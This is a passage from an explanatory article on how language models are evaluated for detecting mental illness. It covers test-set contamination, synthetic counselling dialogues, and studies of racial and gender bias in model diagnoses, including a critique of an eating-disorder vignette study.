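| CLP | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| SWMH | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| T-SID | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The small models match or beat the large ones on all six, though they have less than a hundredth of MentaLLaMA's weights. ChatGPT does worst on T-SID, where the label often depends on something the author wrote elsewhere. Llama 3 had the same difficulty with disclosure labels in Hassan's study. A tuned model can still score well if the tweets differ in topic, date or style between source collections.

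Tuning also helps greatly on the loneliness data, which people labelled by hand, so faulty labels are not the whole explanation. Readers disagree about what counts as lonely, and tuning may teach a model one group's standard. In either case, the model's predictions match the dataset's labels more closely, which raises the F1 score whether or not those labels are right.

### Test sets on the open web

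Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the internet. If that text includes a public test set, the model may have memorised some of the answers, a problem known as benchmark contamination. A research team can keep its test posts out of its own tuning data, but it cannot control what the developer used years earlier.

The IMHI project released all its test data, including both questions and reference answers, on 2 March 2024, according to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Any model whose developer collected web text after that date may have trained on the test data.

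A model could learn the answers in SWMH without ever encountering IMHI, because the posts come from Reddit and each label is the name of the forum where the post appeared. A model trained on Reddit pages that include the forum's name has therefore seen both the posts and their labels. ChatGPT's score of 0.49 suggests that it had not memorised many of these labels by 2023, but this is little evidence about later models.

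Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because most leading developers do not publish their training text. A safer test would use posts written after the model's training ended, or patients' words that have never been online. DAIC-WOZ is somewhat better protected than IMHI because researchers must sign an agreement to get it, although one careless upload could expose the transcripts. Gong and colleagues mention evaluation servers, which run a model on hidden data. These would protect a test set for longer if the model's developer could not keep the questions.

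IMHI scores a model's explanations by comparing them with ones ChatGPT wrote, so a model can raise its score by sounding like ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues partly address this problem by also using 350 explanations written by a human expert. They acknowledge that their automatic measure agrees only moderately with human ratings.

### Artificial patients

Real therapy sessions are private, so researchers increasingly use language models to generate synthetic ones. Hu and colleagues list 31 collections of supportive or counselling dialogue. Of these, 21 are synthetic, only three consist of real exchanges, and the rest are crowdsourced or partly real. English and Chinese account for 28 of the 31, with one each in Persian, Korean and Japanese. The Persian and Korean collections are both synthetic, so their portrayals of distressed speakers depend on what the models learned from other data.

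A synthetic dataset draws its content from its source records and from the text used to train the model that generated it. CPsyCounD, for example, has 3,134 Chinese counselling dialogues generated from the same number of counselling reports. People who never saw a counsellor have no report, so none of the dialogues are based on them.

Generating more dialogues from the same records does not add people to a dataset. Suppose a team has 1,000 interviews, 50 of them with older patients, and has a model write ten variations of each. The new dataset has 500 synthetic interviews with older patients. If 20% of them mention suicide, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, because the interviews are based on only 50 people. Treating them as interviews with 500 different people would give a margin of about 3.5 points.

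The team could instead ask the model to invent older patients. This would improve the balance between age groups, but the new patients would reflect the depictions of old age in the model's training text, including stereotypes. Bleuze cites studies in English and French in which language models invented too many male patients, regardless of how common the condition is in men. A team can correct the ratio of men to women by specifying each patient's sex, but it is much harder to correct the words the model gives those patients.

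Even a well-balanced synthetic dataset may differ from real therapy. Hu and colleagues warn that emotions change more smoothly in generated conversations than in real sessions, and that these conversations may spread the dominant culture's ways of speaking. A model trained on them could do well on a synthetic test set but badly with patients. Synthetic data is still useful for tasks that should not put real patients' privacy at risk, such as training student counsellors or checking that software runs.

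### The same case with a different patient

Language models can also bring in biases from their general training text. The simplest test is to give a model the same psychiatric case several times, changing only the patient's race, gender or another detail. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

A team led by researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, published such a comparison in 2025. According to TechTarget, they gave ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses to the models Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15. Each case stated the patient's race, implied it or left it open. A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3. MD Psych Foundation's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that most diagnosis scores were 1.5 or below. The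 models were more likely to propose inferior treatment when race was stated or implied.

Because of the gap between diagnosis and treatment, a test that checked only the diagnosis would have missed much of the problem. But a score of 1.5 is half the scale, so "less biased" does not mean unbiased, and there were few cases and few raters. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each name a series of models, so the scores cannot be applied to the versions people use now.

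A larger 2025 test, at Mount Sinai in New York, covered emergency medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that researchers gave nine models 1,000 cases, each with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes changed their advice with the profile, including how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment to give, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

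### Ten models and an ambiguous eating disorder

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed psychiatric test so far. The researchers wrote 1,152 short case descriptions, each with a header giving the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, command of English and type of area. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict food and fear gaining weight. The other half were ambiguous and could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. Each model had to give a single diagnosis with no explanation.

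The researchers tested a cheaper and a more capable model from each of five developers: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek models, and two Mistral models. In the clear cases, the models chose anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was, but in the ambiguous cases their answers differed sharply by the patient's race and ethnicity.

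| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |

McCalla and colleagues do not give the last figure in their main results, but it can be calculated from the others because the four groups are equal in size. They write that Black patients were over six times more likely than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression, which confuses odds with probability. The odds ratio is 6.09, but the 62% rate for Black patients is two and a half times the 24.8% rate for White patients. Income made much less difference: 46% of low-income and 40% of high-income patients were diagnosed with depression.

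The results by gender raise doubts about the racial differences. Across all ten models, none of the 720 answers about White women was depression, so every depression diagnosis among White patients was for a man. About half of the 720 answers about White men were depression. Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White men (odds ratio 0.48). The higher rate among Black patients therefore comes entirely from Black women, who received the diagnosis in about nine in ten answers.

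Stereotypes do not explain this well. The usual stereotype of anorexia is an affluent White girl, yet White women's odds of that diagnosis were only a third of White men's. Most of the answers about White women must have been something else, such as avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder. It would be odd for ten models from five developers to share such an unusual association without a single exception.

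A possible explanation is that the clinical text differed between groups. McCalla and colleagues state that it was identical within each matched pair, but their examples of ambiguous wording contradict each other. In one, the patient seems preoccupied with monitoring food, and in another the patient denies this. Differences only between the study's three writing styles would not bias the comparison between groups, but wording that also varied with race and gender could produce the pattern in the results. The vignettes are public, but until someone compares them, the size of the racial differences is uncertain.

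Even if the result holds, it applies to older models and an artificial task. McCalla and colleagues ran most of the tests in October 2025 and the Claude tests in February 2026. They left out GPT-5 and Gemini, and none of the ten models they tested is among the strongest of late 2026. More capable models were not consistently fairer. The odds ratio for depression in Black compared with White patients was lowest for the small Llama model (2.69) and highest for the large Mistral model (11.72). The task also required models to name one diagnosis, which may exaggerate the differences because a slight preference is enough to change the whole answer.

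A word in a header is also a poor substitute for a person's way of speaking. McCalla and colleagues varied whether the patient spoke fluent English, but the cases were written in a clinician's or writer's English. Bleuze cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues on racist decisions that language models make about people because of their dialect. A psychiatric version of that study would present the same symptoms in, for example, African American English and standard American English. This would be closer to the task of a program that analyses patients' own words, since many transcripts don't include the speaker's race.

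### What general-purpose models may do better

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of racial or ethnic bias, with mixed results. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from under-represented groups. In another, GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

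Starting from a general model also has advantages. Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, in *Introducing ELLIPS*, argue that a model with a broad command of language can perform well after training on few patients, which matters because clinical data are so scarce. Ishikawa and Duke's results on E-DAIC support this, since their general-purpose model did better than a text model trained on the corpus's labels, though it also had access to Ellie's questions. GPT-4o-mini's good results for African American participants in DAIC-WOZ are further support, but they are based on only nine depressed people.

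Broad training text probably also contains more dialects and languages than any clinical corpus. Bucur and colleagues cite better results on original Arabic posts than on translated ones, which suggests that large language models have learned something useful about how people write in Arabic. The benefits of tuning on social media may also extend to patients. *MentalGLM Series* (2024) introduces a Chinese counterpart of IMHI and reports that models tuned on it also performed strongly on clinical datasets. None of this establishes that a model recognises depression equally well in every dialect it can process, since a dialect may be common online in jokes and song lyrics but rare in descriptions of illness.

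General-purpose language models have not yet overcome the lack of data from varied patients. Rocca and colleagues cite a study in which models separated people with one diagnosis from healthy controls with an F1 of up to 0.9, but scored no higher than 0.5 when distinguishing between several diagnoses, the harder task and the one clinicians usually face. In 2024, Rocca and colleagues knew of no large public dataset with language from patients across several diagnoses, so researchers had little data for testing how well general-purpose models can tell diagnoses apart.

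Prompting a general model reduces the number of labelled patients needed for training, but not the number needed for testing. If a model finds 80% of the depressed people in a group, a team needs to test it on about 61 depressed people from that group to measure this rate to within ten percentage points. With nine, the margin of error is about 26 points, too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.
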